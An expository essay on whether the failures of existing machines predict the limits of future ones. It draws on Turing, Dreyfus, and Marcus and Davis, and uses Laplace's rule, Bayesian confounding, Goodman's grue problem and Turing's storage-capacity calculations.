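# Whether the limits of existing machines predict the limits of future machines

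## What Turing said about judging machines by the machines one has seen

People often conclude that no machine will ever do what existing machines fail to do. The British mathematician Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, examined this inference in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), published in the philosophy journal *Mind*. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He spent much of the paper answering objections, and under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities" he dealt with people who grant that machines can do many things but add that "you will never be able to make one to do X".

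Turing's examples of X include being kind, having initiative, having a sense of humour, falling in love, and enjoying strawberries and cream. Others are abilities that an outsider could check, such as learning from experience, using words properly, doing something really new, or showing as much "diversity of behaviour" (the range of different tasks one machine can do) as a man. The list also includes the claim that machines cannot make mistakes, which looks odd today. Turing answered that a machine might draw conclusions by generalising from cases, and would then sometimes draw false ones.

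The performance of later machines can settle only the items on Turing's list that show in behaviour. Turing noticed that describing a method by which a machine could do one of these things seldom impressed the critics, who thought any mechanical method "rather base". He took many of their objections to be disguised claims about consciousness. Chess is not on his list, but it makes a convenient example, since anyone can check whether a machine plays it. A clerk in the 1940s who had used a dozen desk calculators, all able to add and multiply but not to play chess, might conclude that no machine ever would play it.

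Turing remarked that people usually offer no support for such conclusions, and he suspected that most of them rest on induction, which means inferring a general claim from observed cases. A man sees thousands of machines in his lifetime. They are ugly, each serves one narrow purpose and is useless for a slightly different one, and any one of them varies very little in what it does. So he concludes that all machines must have these properties. He may not notice that he is making this inference, which Turing compared to a burnt child's fear of fire.

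Turing offered this as a conjecture about other people's psychology ("I believe"). His only evidence is an anecdote that a few years earlier, when hardly anyone had heard of digital computers, people who learned what these machines could do, but not how they worked, tended not to believe it. The anecdote does show the habit of judging machines by those one has seen leading to a false conclusion, since the computers existed.

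Turing had two replies to the induction, one of which concerns the sample. He thought human works and customs were poor material for generalising unless one surveys "a very large part of space-time". His example was that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. Such a child has plenty of evidence and no exceptions, but all of it comes from one place. More English neighbours would not improve it, just as more calculators would not help the clerk. The clerk's sample also depends on what people choose to build. In a talk of about 1951, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing observed that most commercial machinery exists to do one specific job, quickly and with certainty. A firm that sells to accountants has no reason to add chess, so the sample partly reflects what accountants wanted. These points weaken the case for "never",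 but they give no positive reason to expect a chess-playing machine.

Turing's other reply does offer a reason. He wrote that many of the limits people had noticed are associated with the very small storage capacity of most machines, meaning the amount of information a machine can hold, measured in binary digits, or bits. He considered the criticism that machines lack diversity of behaviour to be just another way of saying that they lack storage. He put the capacity of the Brunsviga, a popular desk calculator, at roughly 90 bits. A chess position in the plainest notation (64 squares, each empty or holding one of twelve kinds of piece) takes about 237 bits, so the calculator could not store the position, let alone a method for choosing moves. However, Turing was describing many of the limits, not all of them, and he said he was not claiming mathematical accuracy.

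### The earlier versions

Turing had worked out this diagnosis before 1950. In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947 he granted that "acting like a machine" had come to stand for a lack of adaptability, and thought the reason obvious: past machines had very little storage, and nobody had given them any discretion. He went further in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he finished in the summer of 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory, where he had given up his post that May. (The laboratory's director called the report a "schoolboy's essay".)

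The report opens with five reasons why people assume, usually without argument, that machinery cannot show intelligence. People dislike the thought of rivals, some find the attempt irreverent, some appeal to theorems of mathematical logic, and some hold that any intelligence in a machine merely reflects its maker's. The remaining reason is that the machinery in use until about 1940 was limited, which encouraged the belief that machines were "necessarily limited" to very straightforward and perhaps repetitive jobs.

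Turing illustrated this attitude by quoting the novelist Dorothy Sayers. In *The Mind of the Maker*, a book about creativity and Christian theology, Sayers (1941) attacked the picture of a God who makes the universe like a vast machine, then rests and lets it run down. She thought the analogy obscure. She wrote that we have no experience of machines that produce variety of their own accord, and that the nature of a machine is "to do the same thing over and over again". Turing was interested in how she moved, within a single sentence, from what people have experienced to what a machine is.

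Sayers was writing about God and used the machine as a figure of speech. Her sentence was roughly accurate about the machines her readers knew in 1941, so it would be unfair to treat her as a failed forecaster. Turing quoted her as an example of a common assumption. He replied that the mere existence of machines such as ENIAC, an early American electronic computer, refutes the crude form of that assumption, because they can go through immense numbers of operations without repeating themselves. This answers the words "over and over again" but is a weaker reply to the idea behind them, since a machine that simply counts upwards also goes a very long time without repeating itself, and nobody would call the result variety. Turing conceded that subtler forms of the objection needed a longer answer.

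The earlier versions also help with the question of how seriously to take the 1950 paper. In his introduction to it, the philosopher Jack Copeland quotes the logician Robin Gandy, a friend of Turing's, who remembered the paper as "propaganda", written quickly and with enjoyment, and read aloud with the occasional giggle. Philip Ball, in *Was the Turing test always meaningless*, quotes the English professor Sarah Dillon, who says that Turing was often "kidding". Turing may have been joking about the strawberries, but his explanation that people doubt what machines can do because they have seen only limited ones also appears in a lecture to mathematicians and in a technical report, and he returned to it in the talk of about 1951. His biographer Andrew Hodges, in *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, advises reading the 1950 paper as the successor to the lecture and the report. Few of its first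 readers could have done so, because the report first appeared in print in 1968 and the lecture in 1986, according to Hodges in *Turing Sources*.

### One machine, one design, all machines

The clerk's conclusion mixes three claims that need different kinds of support. "This calculator cannot play chess" concerns one machine, and anyone can test it by trying. "Calculators of this design cannot play chess" also covers machines that no one has built yet, so testing a few is not enough. One has to know how the design works. Its wheels hold the digits of a number and turning the crank adds to them, so more wheels would let it handle longer numbers but not play chess. "No machine can play chess" also covers designs that nobody has thought of. Supporting it would require an argument from something all machines share, and a single machine that plays chess refutes it.

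Such a machine arrived early, at least on paper. Turing's 1948 report mentions chess-playing "paper machines", his term for people who do a computer's work by following written rules exactly with pencil and paper. The timeline in the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* dates the first game played by Turochamp, the chess program he devised with David Champernowne, to the same year. The desk calculator still could not play chess, so the clerk was right about that machine and its design but wrong about machines in general.

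At several points in the 1950 paper, Turing distinguished claims about existing machines from claims about possible ones. He imagined someone asking why the matter could not be settled at once by giving the conversation test to the computers already in working order. He answered that the question was whether "there are imaginable computers which would do well". That question would remain open even if every computer then running failed the test.

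A harder case comes from mathematical logic. In the 1930s Turing proved that for any digital computer, even one with unlimited storage, there are yes-or-no questions that it will answer wrongly or never answer. Critics took this as proof that machines have a disability from which people are free. Turing replied that nobody had proved people are free of it, and that a person who catches a machine out with such a question has beaten only that machine, since another may answer the same question correctly. There is still a limit on all machines, because no single machine can answer the whole family of such questions correctly. But Turing proved this limit from the definition of a computing machine, and he could not have established it by watching machines fail.

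Turing saw the same mistake in how people used a remark by Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she wrote that the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed and never finished, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Later readers turned this into a law about all machines. The physicist Douglas Hartree, whom Turing quotes with approval, read it more narrowly. He wrote that the machines built or planned in her day did not seem able to originate anything, but that whether some electronic machine might do so was an open and exciting question.

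Turing then questioned even the narrow reading. The Analytical Engine was a universal machine, one that, given the right program, can imitate any other digital computer. If any digital computer could originate something, the engine could imitate that computer, provided it had enough storage and speed. So an apparent limit of the engine's design might have been a limit of its size. The argument doesn't apply to the desk calculator, which is not universal, and it depends heavily on the condition about storage and speed.

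### The machines in question now

Today the same three claims are mostly about neural networks, which Turing also studied early. The 1948 report describes "unorganised machines", networks of identical simple units wired together at random. An outside teacher makes some connections effective and others ineffective until the network does something useful. Copeland writes in his introduction to the report that, as far as anyone knows, Turing was the first to think of building computers this way. Turing had only pencil and paper. In 1954 Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the first computer simulations of such networks, with at most 128 units and connections of adjustable strength, and trained them to recognise simple patterns.

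A modern neural network is a much larger relative of theirs. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by the strength of its connection, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. These strengths and a few similar adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, which are set by training. To train a network for chess, one could feed in positions from masters' games as lists of numbers and have the network score every possible move. The parameters start out random, and so do the scores. After each position, a program compares the scores with the move the master played and shifts every parameter slightly in whichever direction would have raised that move's score. It repeats this millions of times. Nobody writes rules for how the network should use a knight, whereas Turing and Champernowne had to write down the rules for Turochamp.

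A language model is a neural network that learns in much this way from text. It predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from the text so far, and writes by adding one predicted piece after another. Developers usually train it further, for instance on answers that people have rated. Because people record chess games as text, a language model may produce chess moves even though nobody built it to play chess.

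A model's design is its architecture (how many kinds of unit it has and how they connect) and its training method. Scaling means making the model larger, or training it with more data and computation, without changing the design. If a small model makes illegal chess moves and a larger one of the same design does not, the limit came from scale. Researchers mostly detect such limits with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. A chess benchmark might hold 500 positions, each with a known best move. A score of 40 per cent on it is a fact about one model. "Language models cannot look ahead" is a broader claim about a design, and "machines cannot look ahead" is a claim about all machines, like the clerk's.

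There are three views of why present machines have limits. The limits may be lasting, so that later machines will have them too. They may come from small capacity and disappear as capacity increases. Or they may come from a particular design, in which case more capacity will not remove them but a different design might.

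## The case for expecting observed limits to last

Turing described the inference from existing machines to all machines mainly in order to reject it. Its defenders can state it better than he did, with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every machine that anyone has observed fails to do X.
2. Future machines will resemble the observed ones in whatever makes those fail.
3. So future machines will fail to do X too.

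The clerk with the desk calculators had evidence only for the first premise. Anyone defending the inference has to explain what causes the failure and why later machines will share that cause.

Mays, a philosopher at Manchester, where Turing also worked, made an early case for lasting limits. In *Can Machines Think?*, he replied to Turing's 1950 paper that a conceivable machine need not be a possible one. Logic allows an elephant to have wings, but there may be physical reasons why none has them. Mays thought engineers were already running into a limit on the useful size of computers, though he allowed that he might be wrong. He also cited the historian of technology Lewis Mumford, who had written in 1934 that the printing press, the water turbine and even the telephone system had reached the end of their development.

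A physical limit on size would apply to future machines too, so Mays offered the right kind of reason, but he was wrong about the facts. Engineers later shrank the components and got far more storage and speed without building a computer the size of the Empire State Building (Mays's example). The telephone system also developed much further.

### Dreyfus and the stalled programs

By 1965, the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had a decade of AI programs to examine. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, he argued that the field repeatedly achieved dramatic early success and then ran into unexpected difficulty.

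Machine translation was Dreyfus's clearest case. In 1954 Anthony Oettinger produced a mechanical dictionary, which replaced the words of one language with those of another. Over the next ten years five government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on translation research, but by the end no program could reliably use context to choose the right translation of a word. Theorem proving also stalled after early success. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program could prove simple school theorems by 1959, and the next year he wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they did not. Dreyfus described a similar pattern in chess. He admitted that his fourth area, pattern recognition, such as reading print, had seen no simple early success, so the pattern of early success followed by stalled progress fits three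 of his four areas.

Dreyfus drew partly on Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation, to explain why a stall is informative. In their first year, translation researchers solved a large number of problems and concluded that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel pointed out that they had solved the simplest problems and that the few remaining ones were "very hard indeed". People naturally solve the easy problems first, so the share they have solved is a poor measure of how far they still have to go.

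Dreyfus saw two ways to read a slowdown. The approach may lead to the goal but get harder to advance, as it gets harder to go faster near the speed of light. Or the approach may not lead to the goal at all. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early anthology on AI, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus remarked that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. The climber's progress is real and measurable, but it ends at the top of the tree.

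In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) called the optimists' mistake the "fallacy of the successful first step", a name he credited to Bar-Hillel. The book's main example is STUDENT, a program by Daniel Bobrow that solved algebra problems stated in English. STUDENT cut sentences at cue words such as "times" and "equals", turned the pieces into variables, and tried to solve the resulting equations. If it couldn't, it cut the sentences differently. This worked because the pieces of an algebra problem, unlike those of ordinary conversation, have to form equations with a solution. STUDENT would treat "the number of times I went to the movies" as the product of "number of" and "I went to the movies". Bobrow called the system "a first step toward natural language communication with computers". Dreyfus replied that five years had passed without a more sophisticated successor, and that he could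 not see why anyone expected one, given how much the program depended on its narrow subject.

Pointing out the fallacy removes one reason to expect success, but it gives no reason to expect failure, since early progress sometimes does lead to more. Dreyfus recognized this in the 1965 paper, where he wrote that to show the difficulties were "more than temporary", one would have to show that machines have inherent limitations that people don't. He therefore proposed a cause for the difficulties.

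Computers, he argued, can only take in information as separate, explicit pieces. People keep a mass of background at the edge of their attention and let it guide what they notice. His example was betting on horses. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, the jockey and past results, but the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. A machine that examined every possibly relevant fact would never finish. A machine with a fixed list of facts would sometimes leave out the one that mattered. (Bettors lose money on allergic horses too, so the example describes the programs better than it explains human success.)

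This account competes with Turing's. Dreyfus complained that Bobrow and his supervisor, Marvin Minsky, dismissed current difficulties as technological, blaming, for instance, the small memories of existing machines. If the problem is finding the relevant fact, a larger memory only gives the program more to search. Dreyfus quoted an observation that programs so far "bog down inexorably as the information files grow". He thought it reasonable to suppose that digital storage would never be adequate for the task.

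Dreyfus's critics thought he had simply run out of ideas for programs. Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, in which he accused Dreyfus of concluding that no algorithm could work because he could not imagine how one could. The charge has some force, because in the horse-racing argument Dreyfus treats two kinds of program, one that checks everything and one with a fixed list, as the only kinds.

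Dreyfus himself pointed out another gap in his argument. He granted that a digital computer with enough memory and time could in principle simulate any physical process, including the brain. He set this aside because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take too long. But these limits of knowledge and speed do not make it impossible for a digital computer to do what a brain does, so they are not enough to support a claim about all digital computers.

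Even at his most pessimistic, Dreyfus limited his claims to certain kinds of machine. He thought further progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", with the brain as their only existing model. His comparison with alchemy also leaves room for success by a different method, since people did eventually make gold from lead, once they worked on the nucleus instead of mixing chemicals. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had suggested a computer whose individual components would not carry out simple, easily described functions. That description fits neural networks fairly well, and Dreyfus welcomed them in later work with his brother Stuart. The brothers liked that nobody has to supply such a network with rules drawn from a theory of the subject.

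In 1972, however, Dreyfus had been less welcoming of trainable networks. The book mentions Frank Rosenblatt, who built some of the first ones, but it says that this line of work had produced "no interesting results" and leaves it out. Dreyfus, who had warned against reading too much into early success, gave too much weight to the networks' early failure. The networks that eventually worked also ran on ordinary digital computers, whose limits he thought he had found.

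Neural networks have since ended the stall that Dreyfus found in all four areas. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, lecture slides on the 1965 paper, claims that these networks outperform people in every area except problem solving. The claim is generous, particularly about translation, and the slides are teaching material rather than a study. Problem solving has also advanced considerably since May 2024.

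### Marcus and Davis on failures that come back

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis have made the most prominent recent version of the argument, about language models. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander objected that whenever Marcus found a task that a model failed, a bigger but similar model soon passed it. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus conceded that newer models had fixed several of the pair's old examples, but he thought the test should be whether the same general kinds of failure kept returning, not how many examples had been fixed. He listed failures in biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, failures to keep track of objects and people, and remarks that do not follow from what came before. When Davis asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, it arrived at an answer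 of nine months.

Examples of a model's failures are a poor guide to its next failure unless we know what kind of failure they are. Suppose a model gives absurd answers about a dead cow, a lost set of keys and a melting ice cube. If we have only this list, each error might have its own cause. A developer could add text about cows, keys and ice to the training data, and nobody could tell from the list what would go wrong next.

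Marcus and Davis think the failures share a cause, which is that the models learn patterns in how people use words but have no model of the world, meaning no internal record of what objects exist, where they are and what affects what. Anyone who accepts this explanation can predict failures that nobody has seen yet. For example, the models should also get a question about spilt milk wrong if it is worded in an unfamiliar way, and a larger model of the same design should have the same trouble. The explanation gives a reason to expect these failures only while the design stays the same. Marcus made an exception for language models combined with symbolic systems, which are programs that work on explicit facts and rules, and he expected the old limitations to persist only until someone found a better approach.

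An explanation can also be circular. Dreyfus had accused the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of adopting a hypothesis about human thought, writing programs based on it, and then citing the programs as evidence for it. Likewise, if a language model's failures are the only sign that it lacks a model of the world, then citing that lack to explain the failures adds nothing. Marcus did have a separate reason for thinking that language models lack one, which was that developers train them on sequences of words. But his critics doubt that his conclusion follows. A network that has to predict the next sentence of a story might do better if it kept track of where the characters are, so training might produce a record of their locations. A proof that a particular design cannot do a particular thing would be stronger evidence of a limit, and researchers have such proofs for some designs.

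The critics also had less evidence than their confident claim suggests, though this was hardly their fault. OpenAI never gave them the access to GPT-3 they requested in 2020. They tested GPT-3 on roughly 150 examples through someone else's account, and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, on only 14. Google did not answer Marcus's request to test its image generator, Imagen. Marcus wrote that under these conditions the best one could develop was "a pretty good hunch". He nevertheless named six systems, including Imagen, as having solved none of the problems. Other researchers independently reported similar failures, which supports his case.

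Marcus then offered to bet on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He predicted that if it had "basically the same architecture" with more data, he and Davis would need only a day with it to find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. He deserves credit for making a prediction, but he could easily win this bet even if the model were very good. If GPT-4 failed only one such question in fifty, two experienced people who tried 500 in a day would still find about ten failures. A kind of failure can recur in every new model while becoming steadily rarer. Whether that is a lasting limit depends on whether the term means that the failure still happens or that it happens as often as before.

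### Twenty failures in twenty machines

How much should a long run of failures count if one has no explanation for it? Suppose someone has watched twenty machines try X, and all twenty failed. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for cases like this in the eighteenth century, now known as the rule of succession. It treats every machine as having the same unknown chance p of failing and, before anyone has looked, it counts every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n failures in n machines, each value of p gets a weight of pⁿ, which is the chance it gave to that run of failures. The chance that the next machine fails is then the weighted average of p:

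∫ pⁿ⁺¹ dp ÷ ∫ pⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

For twenty machines this comes to 21/22, or about 95 per cent.

That figure covers only the next machine, so it supports the clerk less than it seems to. By the same reasoning, the chance that the next m machines all fail is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After twenty failures, this is about 51 per cent for the next twenty machines and 17 per cent for the next hundred, and it falls towards zero as m grows. Laplace's rule therefore doesn't support the claim that no machine will ever succeed, however long the run of failures.

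Repeated failures can lead someone to conclude that no machine will ever do X only if she gives that conclusion some probability at the start. Suppose she gives even odds to X being impossible for every machine and to Laplace's assumption of an unknown p. Twenty failures were certain if X is impossible, but had a probability of 1/21 on Laplace's assumption. She therefore ends up 21/22 sure that X is impossible, which is also the probability Laplace's assumption alone gives to the next attempt failing.

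Both calculations require the next machine to be exchangeable with the earlier ones. Cases are exchangeable if reordering them would not change the probability of any set of results. The twenty-first calculator from the same shelf meets this condition, but an electronic computer does not, because anyone who knew how it worked would have had different expectations of it wherever it came in the order. The figure of 21/22 therefore applies to the next calculator but not to the computer.

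Laplace applied his rule, which relies only on counting past cases, to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. He added that a person who understood what causes day and night would be far more confident than the rule allows.

### When every observed machine was small

The woman who ended up 21/22 sure compared "machines cannot do X" with only one alternative. Turing's explanation suggests another, that small machines cannot do X but some large ones can. If all twenty machines were small, this hypothesis and "machines cannot do X" both predict twenty failures with certainty.

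By Bayes's rule, the odds between two claims after some evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under the two claims. Here the evidence had a probability of 1 under both claims, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Someone who began at three to one in favour of "small machines cannot" would still be at three to one after twenty failures or twenty million. Statisticians call this confounding. Every machine in the sample was small, so the sample cannot show whether failure goes with being a machine or with being small. Optimists cannot cite the failures of small machines as evidence that size is the cause, either.

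Only a test on a large machine can show whether machines cannot do X or the earlier ones were just too small. If a large machine does X, "machines cannot" is false. If it fails, "machines cannot" becomes more likely but not certain, because a machine may have enough storage and still lack a suitable program. Suppose that, if size was the obstacle, each large machine has an even chance of success. Each failure then doubles the odds on "machines cannot", so five separate failures would raise them from 1:3 to 32:3, which is better than ten to one.

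A shared design causes the same trouble as a shared size. If all twenty machines also worked in the same way, "machines of this design cannot" fits the record just as well. Someone who wants to separate the three claims needs machines that differ from the old ones in one respect at a time:

| Claim | Large machine, old design | Small machine, new design |
|---|---|---|
| No machine can do X | Fails | Fails |
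| Small machines cannot do X | May succeed | Fails |
| Machines of this design cannot do X | Fails | May succeed |

Engineers tend to change a machine's size and design at the same time. When a large machine of a new design does something that machines supposedly could not do, it refutes that claim but leaves open whether the size or the design made the difference. The programs Dreyfus criticized ran on the small computers of the 1950s and 1960s, and were broadly alike in handling symbols by explicit rules. The neural networks that later did well at the tasks he discussed had a different design and also vastly more storage and speed. Their success shows that he was wrong about digital computers, but it does not by itself show that he was right about the design of the early programs, because nobody has given those programs the same resources.

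### Which generalisations carry over to new cases

People nonetheless generalise successfully all the time, often from very few cases. In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what separates the generalisations that work from those that don't. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have good reason to think that other pieces do, but if one man in a room is a third son, we have no reason to think that the others are. Goodman called generalisations like the one about copper projectible, meaning that observed cases support conclusions about unobserved ones.

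He also showed that the difference does not lie in how well a generalisation fits the record. He invented the word "grue" to make the point. With 2030 as the date, a thing is grue if it is green and has been examined before 2030, or if it is blue and has not been. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" disagree about emeralds first examined in 2030 or later. Similarly, "machines cannot" and "small machines cannot" fit the same record, and unlike the claim about grue, neither sounds silly, but only the first applies to large machines.

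Goodman's solution was to trust "entrenched" words, meaning those with a good track record in past generalisations. This helps with emeralds but hardly at all with machines. People had made sound generalisations about machines for centuries, such as that they wear out, need power and do one job, so the word "machine" is well entrenched and the clerk's conclusion looks reasonable by Goodman's test. But that track record came from machines that do one job, and the question was whether a new kind of machine would be like them.

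The English logician John Venn met a related difficulty in the 1860s. He imagined that nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with consumption benefit from it, and asked what to advise a consumptive Englishman. The man belongs to both groups, and their figures support opposite advice. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, the reference class being the group about which one generalises. Every new machine raises it. The first electronic computers belonged both to the class of machines, which did not play chess, and to the class of machines with thousands of bits of storage, about which nobody yet knew anything. A common recommendation is to use the narrowest class for which good figures exist, but the narrowest class for a really new machine contains only that machine.

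The example of copper suggests three things to look for instead. People have tested copper wires, coins and pipes, hot and cold, from many mines, so the result does not depend on an accident the samples shared. Physicists know that copper conducts because some of its electrons can move freely through the metal. And the next piece will also be copper. Under these conditions, a single test is nearly enough. The clerk's prediction met none of them, because his calculators were alike, he had no theory of why they failed, and the next machine was not a calculator.

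Dreyfus did much better than the clerk, at least if his claim is limited to programs made of explicit rules. His cases covered several tasks and research groups, and he had proposed a cause. His prediction also held for a while for these programs. In 1972 he looked again at the best work of the early 1960s and found that seven years had produced none of the promised generalisations. He went wrong when he extended his conclusion to digital computers in general, a class that also included Rosenblatt's networks.

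### Whether language models are all of one kind

People who expect the failures of language models to last can accept everything so far and still defend their prediction. The models that Marcus and Davis discussed have much in common. GPT-2, GPT-3 and their successors are all transformers, neural networks of one broad architecture, and all learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. If the next model is another transformer trained this way, it is of the same kind as the earlier ones, and it is fair to infer from their failures that it will fail in similar ways.

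Those who expect observed limits to last can also answer the objection about size. The clerk's machines were all small, but GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. If the same kinds of failure appear at both sizes, the sample includes what the clerk lacked, a larger machine of the old design. Anyone who still blames size has to say how large would be large enough. Otherwise they can dismiss any failure by saying the model was too small.

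This reply makes the argument far stronger than anything Turing considered, but it depends heavily on what counts as the same kind of machine. Marcus's condition for his bet mentioned only the architecture and the amount of data. Training method is also part of a design, and it was changing even then. Marcus noted that the newer versions of GPT-3 had been through some reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good answers, as well as learning from text. A defender could count a model with much more of that training as another transformer or as something new. Marcus's exception for combinations with symbolic systems is just as open to interpretation, since it might cover a language model that writes and runs a short program to check its answer. Defenders would have to settle such questions before seeing the results for the prediction to be a real test, because otherwise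 they could attribute every success to a new kind of machine and every failure to the old kind.

Even with the class fixed, Laplace's rule does not fit the models, because it requires exchangeable cases and the order of the models matters. Marcus agreed with Alexander that the probability of a correct answer to any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If successive models failed 40, 20 and 10 per cent of a set of questions, the average of the three figures would be a poor prediction of the next one. The rate need not fall to zero, however, just as Dreyfus's tree climber gets closer to the moon without ever reaching it. Someone who expects the failures to last has to say at what failure rate the decline will stop, and what in the design will stop it there.

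## The case that small storage explains narrow behaviour

Turing expected many of the failures people saw in machines to disappear in larger ones, and he measured a machine's size by its storage capacity. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he defined the storage capacity of a machine with N possible states as log₂ N binary digits, or bits. A state is one complete arrangement of everything in the machine that can vary. A light switch has two states, so its capacity is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Two switches have four states between them, so their capacity is 2 bits. Because capacity is a logarithm, joining two machines adds their capacities, although it multiplies their numbers of states.

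The definition covers paper as well as machinery. In 1950 Turing imagined a person calculating by hand on 100 sheets, each with 50 lines of 30 digits. The sheets can hold 150,000 decimal digits, or about 498,000 bits, since a decimal digit is worth about 3.32 bits (log₂ 10). He pointed out that this was about three times the capacity of the computer then running at Manchester.

The 1948 report lists the capacities of several machines, including the ACE, which Turing designed for the National Physical Laboratory. The table below adds his 1950 figure for the Manchester machine and the number of states each capacity allows.

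| Machine | Capacity in bits | Possible states, about |
|---|---|---|
| Brunsviga desk calculator | 90 | 10^27 |
| ENIAC, without punched cards | 600 | 10^181 |
| Manchester machine, 1948 | 1,100 | 10^331 |
| ACE, as proposed | 60,000 | 10^18,062 |
| Manchester machine, 1950 | 165,000 | 10^49,670 |

(The report's own table dates the smaller Manchester figure to July 1947. This must be a slip, since the timeline from the University of Auckland puts Manchester's success in 1948.)

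Turing wrote that storage capacity, "more than anything else", determines how complex a machine's behaviour can be. The Manchester machine's capacity grew 150-fold in about two years, and in 1950 he remarked that capacities of even a thousand digits had been very rare until fairly recently. Nearly every machine that people had grown up with belonged near the top of the table.

Turing also used the ACE to answer the complaint that machines only repeat themselves. He wrote that, barring breakdowns, it could go through about 10^60,000 operations without repetition. By his own definition, however, a capacity of 60,000 bits allows only 2^60,000 states, or about 10^18,062, so he seems to have written 10 where he needed 2. The slip doesn't affect his argument, because nobody could run a machine for 10^18,062 steps either.

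### What a small store rules out

Some effects of small storage follow from counting alone, whatever the machine is made of. A closed deterministic machine receives nothing from outside, and its present state fixes its next state. With M bits of storage it has at most 2^M possible states, so within 2^M steps it must return to a state it has already been in. The same states then follow in the same order, and the machine repeats that loop forever.

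This bound explains less about real machines than one might expect, because desk calculators were limited by something other than running out of new states. The Brunsviga's 90 bits allow about 1.2 × 10^27 states. A motor that drove it through a million of them every second would need about 39 trillion years to reach the last one.

A machine that receives input need not fall into a loop, but its storage limits how much of the past can affect what it does. If two different histories leave it in the same state, it will behave identically after both. For example, a machine with 20 bits cannot repeat back every five-letter string, because there are about 11.9 million such strings and the machine has only about 1.05 million states. It could repeat back every four-letter string, because there are only 456,976 of them. This limit matters in conversation, where a sensible reply may depend on something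 said half an hour earlier.

Small storage also limits versatility, which Turing called "diversity of behaviour". Suppose the hardware is fixed and the user can change only a program of M bits. There are 2^M such programs, and each one determines how the machine responds to every input. The user can therefore choose among at most 2^M behaviours, and usually far fewer, since many programs duplicate each other or do nothing useful. A ten-bit program allows at most 1,024 behaviours, however good the hardware is.

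How much storage would a machine need if its user wanted complete freedom? Consider all questions that are n bits long and have a yes-or-no answer:

1. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^n questions.
2. A user who wants a particular behaviour picks yes or no for each question, which gives 2^(2^n) possible patterns of answers.
3. M bits select among at most 2^M patterns, so covering all of them takes at least M = 2^n bits.
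4. A table with one bit for each question needs exactly that many, so 2^n bits are also enough.

With n = 3 there are 8 questions and 256 patterns of answers, and the table takes 8 bits. With n = 30 the table takes 2^30 bits, or about 10^9. Thirty bits is roughly six letters, so a billion bits is enough to allow every pattern of answers only when the questions are very short. Doubling the question length to 60 bits raises the requirement to about 10^18 bits.

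Most patterns cannot be produced by a program much shorter than the table. Programs ten bits shorter than the table can produce at most one pattern in 1,024, and programs twenty bits shorter at most one in about a million. A small machine therefore cannot do most conceivable tasks. But most of these patterns are irregular sequences of yeses and noes that nobody would want. The tasks people care about tend to have some regularity that a program can exploit.

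### Whether "narrow" is just another word for "small"

Turing went further in 1950 than these bounds allow when he called the complaint about diversity of behaviour "just a way of saying" that a machine cannot have much storage. If the two complaints were the same, a machine with little storage would have to be narrow, and a narrow machine would have to have little storage. Counting supports the first implication, but the second is false. By Turing's definition, a wall of 165,000 light switches connected to nothing has the same storage capacity as the Manchester machine, even though it doesn't do anything.

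Storage limits what a machine can do, but a machine may fall far short of that limit. Turing could reply that he meant what a machine *cannot* do, which for a programmable machine means what it couldn't do with any program. On that reading he is close to right about universal machines, since only storage and speed limit what they can imitate. The wall isn't a counterexample, because nobody can program it. But the Brunsviga doesn't support his case either, since nobody could program it however many wheels it had.

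Turing thought that even a universal machine needed more than storage to hold a conversation. When he restated his main question, he asked whether one particular digital computer could play the imitation game, his conversation test, given adequate storage, enough speed and "an appropriate programme". Later in the paper he wrote that the problem was "mainly one of programming". His view is better put as the historical claim that the machines people had seen were too small for any program to make them versatile, so their narrowness was no evidence about machines with room for a good program.

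The variety of a machine's output is a poor guide to its storage, as one of Turing's experiments shows. He set up a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. A table of all its replies would have 10^16 entries of about 53 bits each, or over 5 × 10^17 bits. Even if Turing's units were forty-bit words, the program took up no more than 40,000 bits. Despite its varied replies, the machine did only one job, turning one number into another, so varied output does not make a machine versatile.

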